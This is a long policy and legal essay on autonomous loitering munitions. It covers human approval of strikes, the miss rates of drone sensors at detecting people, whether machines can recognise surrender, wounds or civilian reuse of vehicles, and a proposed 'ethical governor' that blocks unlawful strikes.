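The usual reply to jamming is to make supervision a condition of use, as the ICRC wants a new treaty to do. A force that couldn't supervise the weapon would not be allowed to use it. Applied strictly, this rule would require a munition to abandon its attack when the link fails.

The military objection to requiring human supervision is that a jammer parked beside each radar would protect it as well as a missile battery could. This is a real disadvantage, but the requirement doesn't have to apply everywhere. A commander could still allow unsupervised strikes on the open sea or in a guarded area with no civilians. Over farmland, the jammer would stop only the strikes that nobody could check.

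The condition also works better if the weapon needs approval to strike than if the supervisor can only veto a strike. If the supervisor is distracted or the link breaks, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Approval also needs less from the link, since the weapon can search alone for 40 minutes, then send a single picture and wait for a yes or no. These short messages are easier to protect from jamming than continuous video. If the picture is 20 seconds old at impact, the arrival model gives a risk of about 1%.

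A munition in this mode is no longer an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person approves each strike. But a person can approve a strike without judging it properly. The operators of the battery that shot down the Tornado had a minute to refuse and did not. The person approving needs the authority to refuse, a view that includes the target's surroundings, and few enough weapons to examine each picture properly. If jamming blocks even this brief exchange, the munition must either abandon the strike or rely on its own sensors to detect anyone near the target, which they may not be able to do.

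## How reliably can sensors detect people near a target?

A munition that has lost its link can protect bystanders only if its own sensors detect them. It must detect a person before it can judge whether that person is a civilian. In clear daylight over familiar ground, good detectors on drones miss between one in nine and one in four people. In places that were not in their training images, they miss about half. An ordinary camera can miss everyone who is in the dark or under a roof.

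### How a person registers on a sensor

Software searches images from a visible-light camera for patches of pixels that resemble the people in its training images. This method needs light, a clear line of sight and some contrast with the background, so it fails in darkness and cannot detect people behind smoke, leaves or roofs. Clothing the colour of the ground can make people nearly as hard to detect. Detection also gets harder with distance, because a person 100 metres or more away may fill only a few pixels.

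A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off according to their temperature, so it works at night and often through thin smoke. To detect a person, it needs a temperature difference between the person and the background. On a hot afternoon, the ground can warm to about the temperature of skin and clothing, so a person blends into it. Engineers call this thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) lists it among the factors that make thermal detection of small drones unreliable, and the same physics applies to people. Roofs and ordinary window glass also block thermal radiation, so the camera can't detect people behind them.

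Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes, which darkness, smoke and dust hardly affect. A person returns a much weaker echo than a vehicle, and the ground returns echoes too. Many radars therefore pick out people by their movement, which shifts the frequency of the echo, but someone sitting still produces almost no shift. Longer radio waves can pass through leaves and some walls, but they give a coarser picture. A Harpy-type seeker sends out no pulses, so it can't detect people this way.

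In the farmland case, the family may still be inside the car. Its roof hides them from an overhead camera, its glass and steel block their body heat, and its metal body reflects radar far more strongly than they do. The munition is therefore much more likely to detect the car than the people in it. It could treat every car as occupied, but it would then also hold fire near empty ones. Treating every barn as occupied would rule out many more strikes.

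Combining sensors helps when their weaknesses differ. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) reports that merging visible and thermal images made people easier to pick out in low-contrast scenes. In the same study, a ground-based lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, penetrated vegetation too poorly to detect objects reliably. A sheet-metal roof blocks visible light, infrared and radar, so combining those sensors does not help detect people under it.

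### A camera aimed at the target

A sensor that guides a weapon needs a detailed picture of the target, so its field of view is usually narrow and may not include people at risk.

Assume that the farmland munition carries a thermal camera with a 2-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, and that the area of effects extends 50 metres from the radar. At the start of the dive described earlier, the camera is about 1,400 metres from the radar, and its image spans 49 metres and covers roughly a quarter of the area of effects. At the last stopping point, 2.4 seconds before impact, the image spans less than 10 metres and covers about 1%. The camera now shows the radar in the most detail, but the family's car, 30 metres away, is well outside the frame.

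A wider lens would cover more ground but show people in less detail. Covering the whole area of effects at the last stopping point takes a field of view of about 20 degrees. With that lens, each pixel would cover nearly 80 centimetres of ground at the start of the dive, more than the width of an adult's shoulders. By the last stopping point, an adult's shoulders would span about three pixels. More pixels or a second camera would ease the trade-off but add cost, and every strike destroys the munition's cameras.

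The munition could also survey the surroundings while circling, before it dives. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed similar software for crewed operations that would monitor the area around a target and alert the crew to additional people, because crews tend to fixate on the target. But someone can still arrive between the survey and impact.

Software can search for people much faster than a human can. Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) had volunteers search drone photographs for a person. Their paper, *Psych-Occlusion*, estimates that someone watching video from a drone 30 metres up would need 18 seconds to search 2,500 square metres, while a computer would need less than a tenth of a second. At the volunteers' pace, searching the whole area of effects would take almost a minute, more than four times the length of the dive. The volunteers did worse as distance grew and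 as more of the body was hidden, even though they knew that every photograph contained a person.

### Tests from drones

A detector scores each possible person and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, so the two need to be judged together.

In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested YOLO11n, a widely used detector that may be small enough to run on a drone's own computer. They used HIT-UAV, a set of thermal drone images with about 12,000 labelled people, and HERIDAL, a set of colour photographs from mountain search exercises. On HIT-UAV recordings kept out of training, the detector missed 45.5% of people and raised 0.14 false alarms per image. On HERIDAL photographs from locations not used in training, it missed 54.9% of people and raised 0.87 false alarms per image.

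A larger model on the ground, which re-examined the 16 most promising spots in each HERIDAL image, cut the miss rate to 46.3%. It needs a radio link to the munition, so it would not help if an enemy jammed that link. The study comes from a company that built its own, much smaller detector, which missed about 90% of the people in the thermal images. The company's other results are more credible because it published this one.

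The false alarm rate also changed from place to place. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold to give half a false alarm per image at one location, and it produced 1.7 times as many elsewhere. In another run, the ratio reached 3.4. An army can't assume that a weapon tuned in one place will behave the same way in another.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), both from a Texas high school, tested detectors on HERIDAL images altered to simulate smoke, dust and failing light. They did the same with SARD, a set of lower-altitude drone images of actors playing lost or injured people. They fixed each detector's threshold beforehand, as a user in the field would have to. The table gives the range of miss rates across three detectors, with each simulated condition at its most severe.

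| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 21–26% | 11–12% |
| Smoke | 59–85% | 61–70% |
| Dust | 90–93% | 84–95% |
| Dim dusk | 100% | 100% |

Sun glare raised one detector's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655 across 862 images. Rain made little difference to the miss rate on SARD, which stayed between 15% and 22%.

The authors did not match these simulated conditions to measurements from real disasters. A detector trained on SARD also performed poorly on real images, finding two of the 759 people in 300 drone images taken at dusk or at night. Darkness is not the only possible explanation, because those images show lit city streets, which look nothing like the scenes in SARD. Extra training on darkened images lowered the miss rate at simulated dusk to between 81% and 94%, but the detector still found only four of the 759 people in the real images.

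For HERIDAL in daylight, the miss rate was 21–26% in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's study, which used the dataset's standard test images, and about 55% in Venkat and Anjali's, which excluded whole test locations from training. Unfamiliar ground may account for only part of the gap, because the studies also used different thresholds and image sizes. The test on unfamiliar locations is more relevant to a weapon that will operate over enemy territory.

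Clothing and movement may affect detection even more than location does. Venkat and Anjali flew a drone over a trail and counted how often a person was among the detector's 16 best guesses in a frame, which is a generous measure. With the drone at 117 metres, the best set-up included a person in red walking on bright gravel in 92% of frames. In later flights at 60 to 117 metres, a person in earth-coloured clothes lay in the open, sat by a tree or stayed half under its branches, and the best set-up included them in no more than 7.5% of frames. With a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres. The samples were small, and the flights did not separate the effects of clothing, posture, height and cover. Still, a farm worker resting in the shade is much more like the person in earth-coloured clothes than the walker in red.

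### Trees, seasons and real searches

Detectors can lose nearly all their accuracy when the view changes. For *ForestPersons*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) photographed volunteers standing, sitting and lying in Korean forests, with cameras 1.5 to 2 metres above the ground to imitate a small drone flying beneath the canopy. They scored detectors by average precision, a figure out of 100 that both misses and false alarms reduce, so it does not convert directly into a miss rate. A detector trained on the SARD dataset scored 90.8 on SARD's own test images and 7.8 on the forest photographs. One trained on the HERIDAL dataset fell from 70.8 to 0.3.

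Those detectors had learned from aerial views, so the new camera angle explains part of the drop. A comparison between seasons removes that difference in angle. On a stricter version of the same score, a detector trained only on winter images scored 66.9 in winter and 6.3 in summer, when leaves hide more of the body. A detector trained on images from every season scored at least 65 in each.

The remedy is to train detectors on images that match the place, season and angle of use. With such data, most detectors in the study scored above 85 on the more lenient measure. An army may be able to gather these images around its own bases, but it will find this harder in territory it doesn't hold. A detector that performed well in February may also be unfit for use by June.

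Results from real searches are mixed. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker missing in Japan. Manzini and Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 images from about three weeks of flights. The same detector had found 84% of people in the HERIDAL dataset. According to Venkat and Anjali's summary, it produced no useful lead in the real search, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people. The missed searchers are better evidence of the detector's limits than the lack of a lead, since the hiker may not have been in any of the images.

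*Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports that a drone's detector found most of the labelled people in two search missions. In a 2021 experiment by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, which Venkat and Anjali also summarise, a drone combined many thermal images taken along its path to blur out the leaves and bring the ground into focus. It found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert.

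That drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of about one metre a second. It covered about six hectares in eight flights, or 0.75 hectares per flight, which is close to the area of effects assumed above. One such flight could check the surroundings of a single radar, provided that the people kept still and were warmer than the ground. Searching the whole 12 square kilometres would take about 1,600 flights. A munition travelling at more than 100 metres a second can't fly this slowly, so a second drone would have to fly low and slowly beside an air-defence unit.

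Published scores for such methods can also leave out the best-hidden people. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) describes a technique that reconstructs the forest floor from ordinary colour images. In three of its test scenes, some people never became visible, and the accuracy scores cover only those who were at least partly revealed. These scores are a fair test of the software that searches the reconstructed image, but they underestimate how many people a weapon would miss.

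### Do detectors miss children more often?

Research on pedestrian detection for cars suggests that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer detectors on four sets of street images. The miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Differences by sex and skin tone were about one point or less overall.

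Children's small size is one likely cause. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a road-camera dataset, reports that a child one metre tall is only about 12 to 23 pixels high in a thermal image, depending on the camera, at the distance where a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must start braking. But size may not be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. Their figure therefore leaves out the distant and partly hidden children whom a detector is most likely to miss.

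A later study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), repeats that detectors miss children more often than adults, but it cites earlier work for this, and its new results cover only posture and hidden parts of the body. All of these studies used cameras at street level. Children also look smaller than adults from overhead, but the gap in detection could be quite different from the air. Aerial datasets may be unable to measure it. *NOMAD* (Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang, 2023), for example, recorded 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding in front of a drone, and all of them were at least 18 years old.

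### Evidence from military systems

The detection tests above come from search and rescue, road safety and academic computer vision. None used a weapon's own sensor in combat, and Kim and colleagues prohibit military use of their forest images.

The military sources are less specific. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments in which software recognised protective symbols such as the red cross, but a family in a car doesn't display one. In June 2025, the software company Palantir demonstrated a targeting tool that marks "transient civilian presences" for a human user to confirm or reject. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the demonstration but gives no accuracy figures.

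Armed forces may have better sensors and unpublished trials, but combat is harder than most of these tests. Earlier strikes fill the air with smoke and dust, soldiers hide their vehicles under nets and trees, and frightened civilians go indoors. A commander relying on such a sensor would need to know its miss rate and false alarm rate in those conditions, at the threshold the weapon uses.

### Three people under one roof

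Suppose a sensor much better than any described above had a miss rate of 5%. It would miss a lone person one time in 20. If three people were present and the errors were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

If a sensor has a one in 20 chance of missing each person, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all three people in a group is one in 8,000. Errors are independent if, for example, random noise in the image causes them. But if the sensor misses people because a roof or smoke covers them, and the three are together, the same cover hides all of them. The chance of missing all three is then one in 20, which is 400 times as high.

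In most cases, some of a sensor's misses are independent and others have a shared cause. Suppose a sensor misses each person in a group of three 5% of the time. In 1% of cases a single obstacle hides the whole group, and the remaining misses are independent. The sensor then misses all three people about once in 99 times. Shared obstacles cause only a fifth of the individual misses, but they make the sensor 80 times as likely to miss the whole group as it would be if all misses were independent. A manufacturer that tests its sensor on one person at a time and multiplies the miss rates will greatly overstate how well the sensor protects families.

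Repeated images help less when a person stays hidden. A munition that circles for 30 seconds may record hundreds of images, and someone walking across a field will probably show up in several. But a person asleep under a tree is as hidden in the ninth image as in the first, unless circling gives the sensor a view through a gap in the leaves. A 45.5% miss rate per image therefore would not fall below 0.1% after nine images, as it would if each image were an independent chance to detect the person.

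### Why "no person detected" is weak evidence

How much reassurance an empty result gives depends on the miss rate and on how likely it was that someone was there to begin with. Let *p* be the chance that a person is near the target before the sensor looks, and *m* the miss rate. If the sensor reports nobody, the chance that someone is there is:

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 - *p*)

False alarms cancel out of the formula as long as they are equally common whether or not a person is present. In the earlier arrival model, *p* was 26% after a 25-minute search with two arrivals an hour. The table applies the formula to that case, treating each miss rate as the chance of missing one person in a single look.

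| Miss rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance that someone is there after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Assumed | 2% |
| 21% | Best detector on HERIDAL, clear daylight | 7% |
| 45.5% | Thermal images, new recordings | 14% |
| 55% | Colour images, new locations | 16% |
| 92.5% | Motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, best set-up | 25% |
| 100% | Simulated dim dusk | 26% |

In the last row, the sensor contributes nothing, but its output is the same as a good sensor's when the field is empty. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this a silent failure. A supervisor can notice a box drawn around a rock, but has no such cue when the sensor fails to draw one around a person.

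Improving the sensor brings less and less benefit when there are some people it can't detect at all. Suppose it misses 5% of people in the open, and one in five people who enter the area is inside a vehicle or under a roof, where it can't detect them. The overall miss rate is then 24%, and the chance that someone is present when the sensor detects no one is 8%. Detecting everyone in the open would lower that chance only to 7%, because five out of six of the people the sensor missed were under cover.

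A manhunt in Germany shows that failing to spot a person in aerial images can be weak evidence that no one is there. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a man suspected of murdering a family in the village of Weitefeld, who disappeared in April 2025. A research aircraft photographed 25 square kilometres from about 300 metres up, with each pixel covering about four centimetres. Using software that highlighted unusual colours, 160 volunteers examined the most important ten square kilometres and marked 405 objects. Police checked 238 of them on the ground and did not find the man.

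His body was found in August in an open field, about 200 metres from where the flight plan had ended. He had sheltered and died in an underground concrete pipe about 100 metres away, and heavy rain had later washed his body out. Better image recognition would not have revealed him inside the pipe.

The automatic methods did worse than the volunteers even on objects that were visible. Anomaly detectors based on machine learning flagged fewer than 30% of the objects the volunteers found, and over 96% of the pixels they flagged were false alarms. The researchers had not adapted these detectors to forests, which probably made the results worse. YOLOv12, a common object detector, failed completely even though the researchers had trained it on their own images.

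A weapon could at least distinguish "nobody detected" from "unable to tell". Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can easily measure the light around it, so software could recognise when conditions are too dark for its detector. It could also recognise other measurable limits, such as a camera view that doesn't cover the whole area of effects, or ground close to body temperature. But it can't recognise an obstacle that looks like part of an ordinary landscape, such as a barn, which looks the same from the air whether it is empty or has a family inside.

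## Can a machine recognise surrender, wounds or a return to civilian use?

A family's car stopping beside the radar gives a sensor something new to detect. If the radar's crew surrender, the same people are still in the same place, and only their legal status has changed. Software can probably recognise the plainest signs of surrender at close range and in good light, but the public evidence for this is limited. A wounded soldier, or a van returned to its owner for civilian use, may show no sign of the change in status.

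### The rules on people out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who is hors de combat. Soldiers who surrender must clearly express that intention, and wounds or sickness count only if they leave a person unable to defend themselves. People lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, so failing to notice a surrender that was obvious in the circumstances is no defence. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out that the duty to verify targets extends to this protection.

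Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army could break this rule without giving an explicit order, by using weapons that keep striking soldiers whether or not they have surrendered. The ICRC sees the greatest danger in swarms and other large-scale use, where an army could expect many strikes to hit people already out of the fight.

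No single gesture means surrender everywhere. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. Context also matters, because a soldier bending to put down a rifle and one about to raise it to the shoulder may produce similar sensor readings.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts by granting that a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, for example by classifying as a soldier any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. But a soldier who has just laid a rifle on the ground still fits that description. To spare this soldier, the weapon has to recognise what people are doing, which is harder than identifying them as soldiers.

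To recognise surrender, a machine also has to interpret what soldiers are doing. In Sparrow's analysis, surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and to signal this plainly enough that missing the signal would be unreasonable. The signals vary between armies and types of unit. Tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag.

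Soldiers may also fake surrender to gain an advantage, which is a form of the war crime of perfidy. If a weapon always spared people with raised hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it approached and go back to fighting once it left. The weapon might detect the deception if they opened fire immediately, but if they raised their hands again, it would have to determine whether the second surrender was genuine.

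The weapon might have to be as reliable as soldiers actually are, as reliable as they would be if they made every reasonable effort, or nearly perfect. Sparrow does not choose between these standards, but expects that in some settings weapons will not meet even the lowest for some time. The table lists the main workarounds Sparrow considers.

| Proposal | How it would help | Sparrow's objection |
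|---|---|---|
| A person approves every strike | The person checks for surrender | The weapon is useless when communications fail or there is too little time |
| Strike only people who are firing | Someone who is shooting has not surrendered | Soldiers can lawfully stop firing until the weapon leaves |
| Use less lethal force, or aim only at the enemy's weapons | A mistake is less likely to kill | Some risk of death remains, and surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked at all |
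| Soldiers carry electronic surrender beacons | The weapon only has to detect an agreed signal | Insurgents would not have them, and beacons get lost or break |
| Use the weapon only in suitable settings, such as against submarines | Surrender is rare or easy to recognise | This rules out many useful roles |

Sparrow considers the last proposal the most promising. Failing that, much depends on how long a "leash" the weapon has. If it strikes soon after launch, at targets already under observation, the user can check beforehand whether they have surrendered. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is already running towards it, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime. Sparrow is undecided about weapons that roam for a long time and choose among targets nobody has observed.

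By Sparrow's figures, an American Mk 48 torpedo fired at maximum range may run for as long as 40 minutes, which is as long as the farmland search takes. The cases differ because the torpedo's crew selected a ship and could check it for signs of surrender, while the munition's user has seen neither the radar nor its operators.

Sparrow also notes that the risk does not keep rising in proportion to time, because troops eventually take surrendered soldiers away as prisoners. The risk to bystanders levelled off in the arrival model for a similar reason. Behind enemy lines, though, no troops are there to take the radar's crew prisoner, so the crew may still be standing with their hands up when the munition reaches them.

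### What machines have been built to recognise

The main example of a weapon said to recognise surrender is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that it can issue spoken warnings and recognise when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands, but gives no test results. Human Rights Watch published a 2007 photograph of the robot in a test with a "surrendering" soldier. The photograph is evidence that the developers tried this function, but it doesn't show how often it worked.

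Later claims rest on the same material. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that machines can reliably recognise gestures of surrender and that some weapons already do. But in the supporting footnote, Wood writes only that certain South Korean weapons "are claimed" to have this ability, citing Velez-Green and a BBC article.

The zone is also an unusually easy place to try to recognise surrender, because the gun doesn't move, its surroundings are familiar, and an intruder has heard a warning. Civilians are so unlikely there that, according to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any person as an enemy. If the gun missed a person's raised hands, it would therefore still treat them as a target. It is unclear whether the gun could fire by itself. Samsung denied in 2010 that it could, but Velez-Green cites several reports that it could,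 with an operator nearby who could switch it off.

The farmland munition would have a much worse view. With the narrow thermal camera assumed earlier, each pixel covers nearly 8 centimetres at the start of the dive, so a forearm is about three pixels long and a rifle barrel is thinner than one pixel. If software needs 2 centimetres per pixel to recognise raised arms, the camera reaches that level of detail about 370 metres from the target, only 0.8 seconds before the last stopping point. That may be enough time for the software, but not for a supervisor to check the result. Circling lower before the dive would give the software and the supervisor more time.

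DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took a different approach to recognising intentions in its URSA programme. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* gives the programme's aim as finding "the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people" before troops meet them. According to GCN (2018), the system would use drones and other sensors to observe how people responded to events, including ones it had created, to help infer their intent. For instance, a drone might broadcast a warning and observe who kept approaching.

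Four companies worked on the programme's first phase, according to *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019). The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, brought in ethics advisers at the start, which Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) describes as the programme's real novelty. DARPA's summary contains no results, and it states that people make the final decision on how to respond.

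URSA is therefore evidence that the US military wanted this ability, but not that anyone achieved it. Reactions are also ambiguous. Someone who is deaf, panicking or unable to understand the language may keep walking after a warning, while an attacker who knows about the test can stop. The purpose of an act may not be visible. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

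### Waiting, doubt and agreed signals

One reply to Sparrow is that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for a clearer sign, because waiting would put only equipment at risk, not the soldier's life. A fake surrender would also be less dangerous because there would be no crew to ambush. This argument is strongest when no one depends on the machine. If it is guarding an outpost or searching for a radar that threatens friendly aircraft, waiting endangers the troops or aircrews it is meant to protect. Waiting also doesn't help an unconscious soldier, who will never give a clearer sign.

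A weapon could also hold fire whenever it was in doubt. Suppose it encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. It recognises 95% of real surrenders and mistakes 5% of the other soldiers for people surrendering. It would strike one of the 20 who were surrendering and spare 49 of the 980 who were still fighting. Many armies could accept sparing one in 20 of the soldiers still fighting.

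But these numbers hold only if the fighters don't adapt. Once they learned that raised hands worked, they could all raise them, and the weapon would spare about 95% of them. Better recognition would make the gesture easier to exploit. Human troops face the same trick, but they can disarm and hold anyone who gives up. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from the Geneva-based security institute DCAF, divides surrender into attempt, processing and completion. A munition can respond to the attempt by holding fire, but it can't search or guard prisoners.

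Sparrow argues that soldiers who surrender to a machine with no troops nearby may legitimately take up arms again after a reasonable time. An army that expected this might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which would endanger those who meant it.

Wood answers that attackers do not have to read minds. The law protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and laying down arms takes away much of a soldier's ability to do harm. This weakens Sparrow's claim that a weapon must detect hidden intentions. But context is still needed, because software can fail to recognise a signal it has never encountered, even one that is clear to a person. Even specialists disagree about some signals. Wood writes that aircraft can surrender by waggling their wings, while Sparrow finds no widely agreed way for them to surrender.

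Armies could reduce this ambiguity by announcing a surrender procedure in advance. In late 2022, Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone. The soldiers were to arrange the surrender through a hotline and then follow the drone to Ukrainian troops. Human operators flew the drones, so people still judged whether the surrender was real.

In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone to spare him. The operators, watching by video, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using drones and ground robots, without sending infantry into the assault. These cases are good evidence that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a drone can lead them away. But people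 controlled the machines remotely in both cases, so neither shows that software can recognise a surrender. A weapon programmed only with the official surrender procedure might have killed the soldier near Bakhmut, because he improvised.

An agreed procedure therefore works as an additional way to surrender, but it is dangerous as the only way. Sparrow makes this point about surrender beacons. A weapon could ignore every other signal only if armies agreed that troops without an active beacon remained targets, and then anyone whose beacon had failed could not surrender to it. A beacon also would not prevent feigned surrender, since a soldier could switch it on when the weapon arrived and off when it left.

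### Wounded soldiers

A thermal camera may record much the same shape whether a soldier lying still is asleep, taking aim, unconscious or recently dead. Detecting a wound is also not enough to identify a protected soldier. As Wood explains, a badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, and the wounded are protected only when they can no longer defend themselves.

Wood argues that the legal duty to recognise that someone is incapacitated depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can see injuries and hear screams, but a pilot strafing the same trench usually can't. On this view, an attack is not automatically unlawful when a weapon with poor sensors hits someone who is already incapacitated.

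This raises the same objection as the duty to cancel, that it rewards armies for buying poor sensors. Wood replies that a weapon's limitations restrict where and when commanders may use it. That reply is convincing for a single strike on soldiers whom the user has good reason to think are fighting, but much less so for a second strike in the same place.

Suppose the first munition hits a trench with 12 soldiers in it, killing two and wounding six. Six of the ten survivors are now wounded, so a second munition that searches for human heat shapes and selects one at random is more likely to select a wounded soldier than an unhurt one. Some of the wounded could still fight, but the user cannot know how many. Wood accepts that anti-personnel weapons must either have at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat or operate in a way that avoids the problem, such as by striking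 only once.

### Vehicles that go back to civilian use

Objects become military objectives through their nature, location, purpose (their intended future use) or current use. A weapon's sensors can often identify an object's type, but location, purpose and use depend on what people are doing with it and why. In an ICRC example, a truck requisitioned to carry troops is a target only because of that use, and destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring any military advantage.

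Suppose a district has 100 identical delivery vans, each on the road for ten hours a day. An army borrows ten of them to carry troops for two of those hours, then returns them to their owners. On average, 2% of the vans on the road are carrying soldiers. A munition that recognised this type of van perfectly and struck the first one it found would hit one in civilian use 98% of the time. Even if the army's opponents knew which ten vans it borrowed, a strike on one of them at a random moment on the road would hit it in civilian use 80% of the time.

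Wood notes that equipment shortages have led Russia and Ukraine to use civilian vehicles for supplies, assault troops and medical evacuation. The same van might therefore carry an assault team to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. Armies that regularly use civilian vehicles are supposed to mark them, but a marking helps a sensor only if the army applies it and someone removes it when the van returns to civilian use.

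A person can sometimes follow such a vehicle and work out who is inside. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used Harop munitions against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) records that the Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept a human in the loop. An operator could have watched the volunteers board and chosen that bus, whereas a target profile for buses would also have matched the next bus on the road.

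Recognising an object that is a military objective by nature largely establishes its status. A tank or an air-defence radar does not switch to civilian use later the same day, so the user's judgement at activation is likely to hold 40 minutes later. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets for this reason. It contrasts a submarine, whose signature is unlike a merchant ship's, with the utility trucks that soldiers use, which look like those of fleeing civilians.

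The restriction reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. Wood acknowledges that radar-seeking missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, and that some anti-tank weapons may mistake construction or farm machinery for armour. If a tank's crew surrender, the tank remains a military object, but the people standing on it with their hands raised are protected.

### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to strike people directly. Its main reason is that human behaviour in battle varies too much for any stored profile to cover, so users can't ensure at activation that every strike will be lawful. Some experts at the Stockholm workshop described by Bruun and colleagues similarly argued that certain legal judgements depend on context in ways that technical indicators can't capture. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent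 and argues that a new ban would work best if adopted before such weapons spread.

Wood replies that the law regulates how people use weapons and does not require the weapons themselves to distinguish lawful targets from protected people. A grenade, for example, can't recognise a surrender either. In wars between uniformed armies, Wood expects software to recognise combat dress about as well as a soldier could. Where fighters wear no uniform, a weapon could hold fire until someone aimed or fired a gun at people it was protecting. This would spare most civilians, but also lookouts, people calling in mortar fire and people laying bombs.

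Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood concludes that if both weapons are available and the drone is not needed elsewhere, the law requires the attacker to use the drone.

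The comparison is sound for civilians, but it leaves out surrender. Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier in the building. Unlike a bomb, a drone moving from room to room gives soldiers time to surrender, and some probably would. Shooting them anyway would be hard to reconcile with Wood's own view that the law forbids weapons that guarantee the death of all enemy combatants.

Wood is right that a weapon's inability to recognise surrender does not make every use of it unlawful, or artillery would be unlawful too. But a shell lands soon after someone chooses where to aim it. If a weapon searches for people for 40 minutes, they have far longer to surrender or be wounded before it strikes, and nobody checks whether this has happened. The legal case for permitting autonomous anti-personnel weapons is therefore strongest for brief strikes on soldiers already under observation, but autonomy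 is also least useful in those strikes.

Commanders would need to know how often a particular weapon misses a surrender, at the distance and angle from which it attacks, to permit anything broader case by case. Neither Wood nor Velez-Green gives such a figure, even for the SGR-A1. Until armies have this figure, the ICRC's ban is the safer rule for weapons that search for people, although it would prohibit some uses that existing law allows.

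## How would a weapon suspend its own attack, and what would that cost?

A weapon that recognises only some of the people it should spare could still hold fire when it does recognise them. Its software would monitor the target's surroundings and block, delay or break off the strike. Researchers have demonstrated one such function in simulation and proposed simpler ones. With a mediocre sensor, such a function would remove roughly half of the danger to bystanders in the farmland case. It would also stop some lawful strikes, and most of them if the weapon held fire whenever the picture was unclear.

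### Governors, refusals and alerts

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the most elaborate version with US Army funding. The "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes a strike and the controls that release the weapon. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within safe limits. The governor allows a strike only if it passes four checks:

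1. The software is confident enough that it has identified the target correctly.
2. No coded prohibition applies, such as a ban on damaging hospitals.
3. At least one mission order requires the strike. Permission alone is not enough.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point would destroy the target without more civilian harm than a table allows for a target of that importance.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the strike and reports the reason. It repeats the checks each time the software proposes a strike, so it could block an attack that was acceptable a moment earlier if a civilian has since entered the area.

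Arkin's team tested this on a simulated armed drone. In one test, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike under a rule protecting cultural property. The test recreated a 2006 case in which US forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

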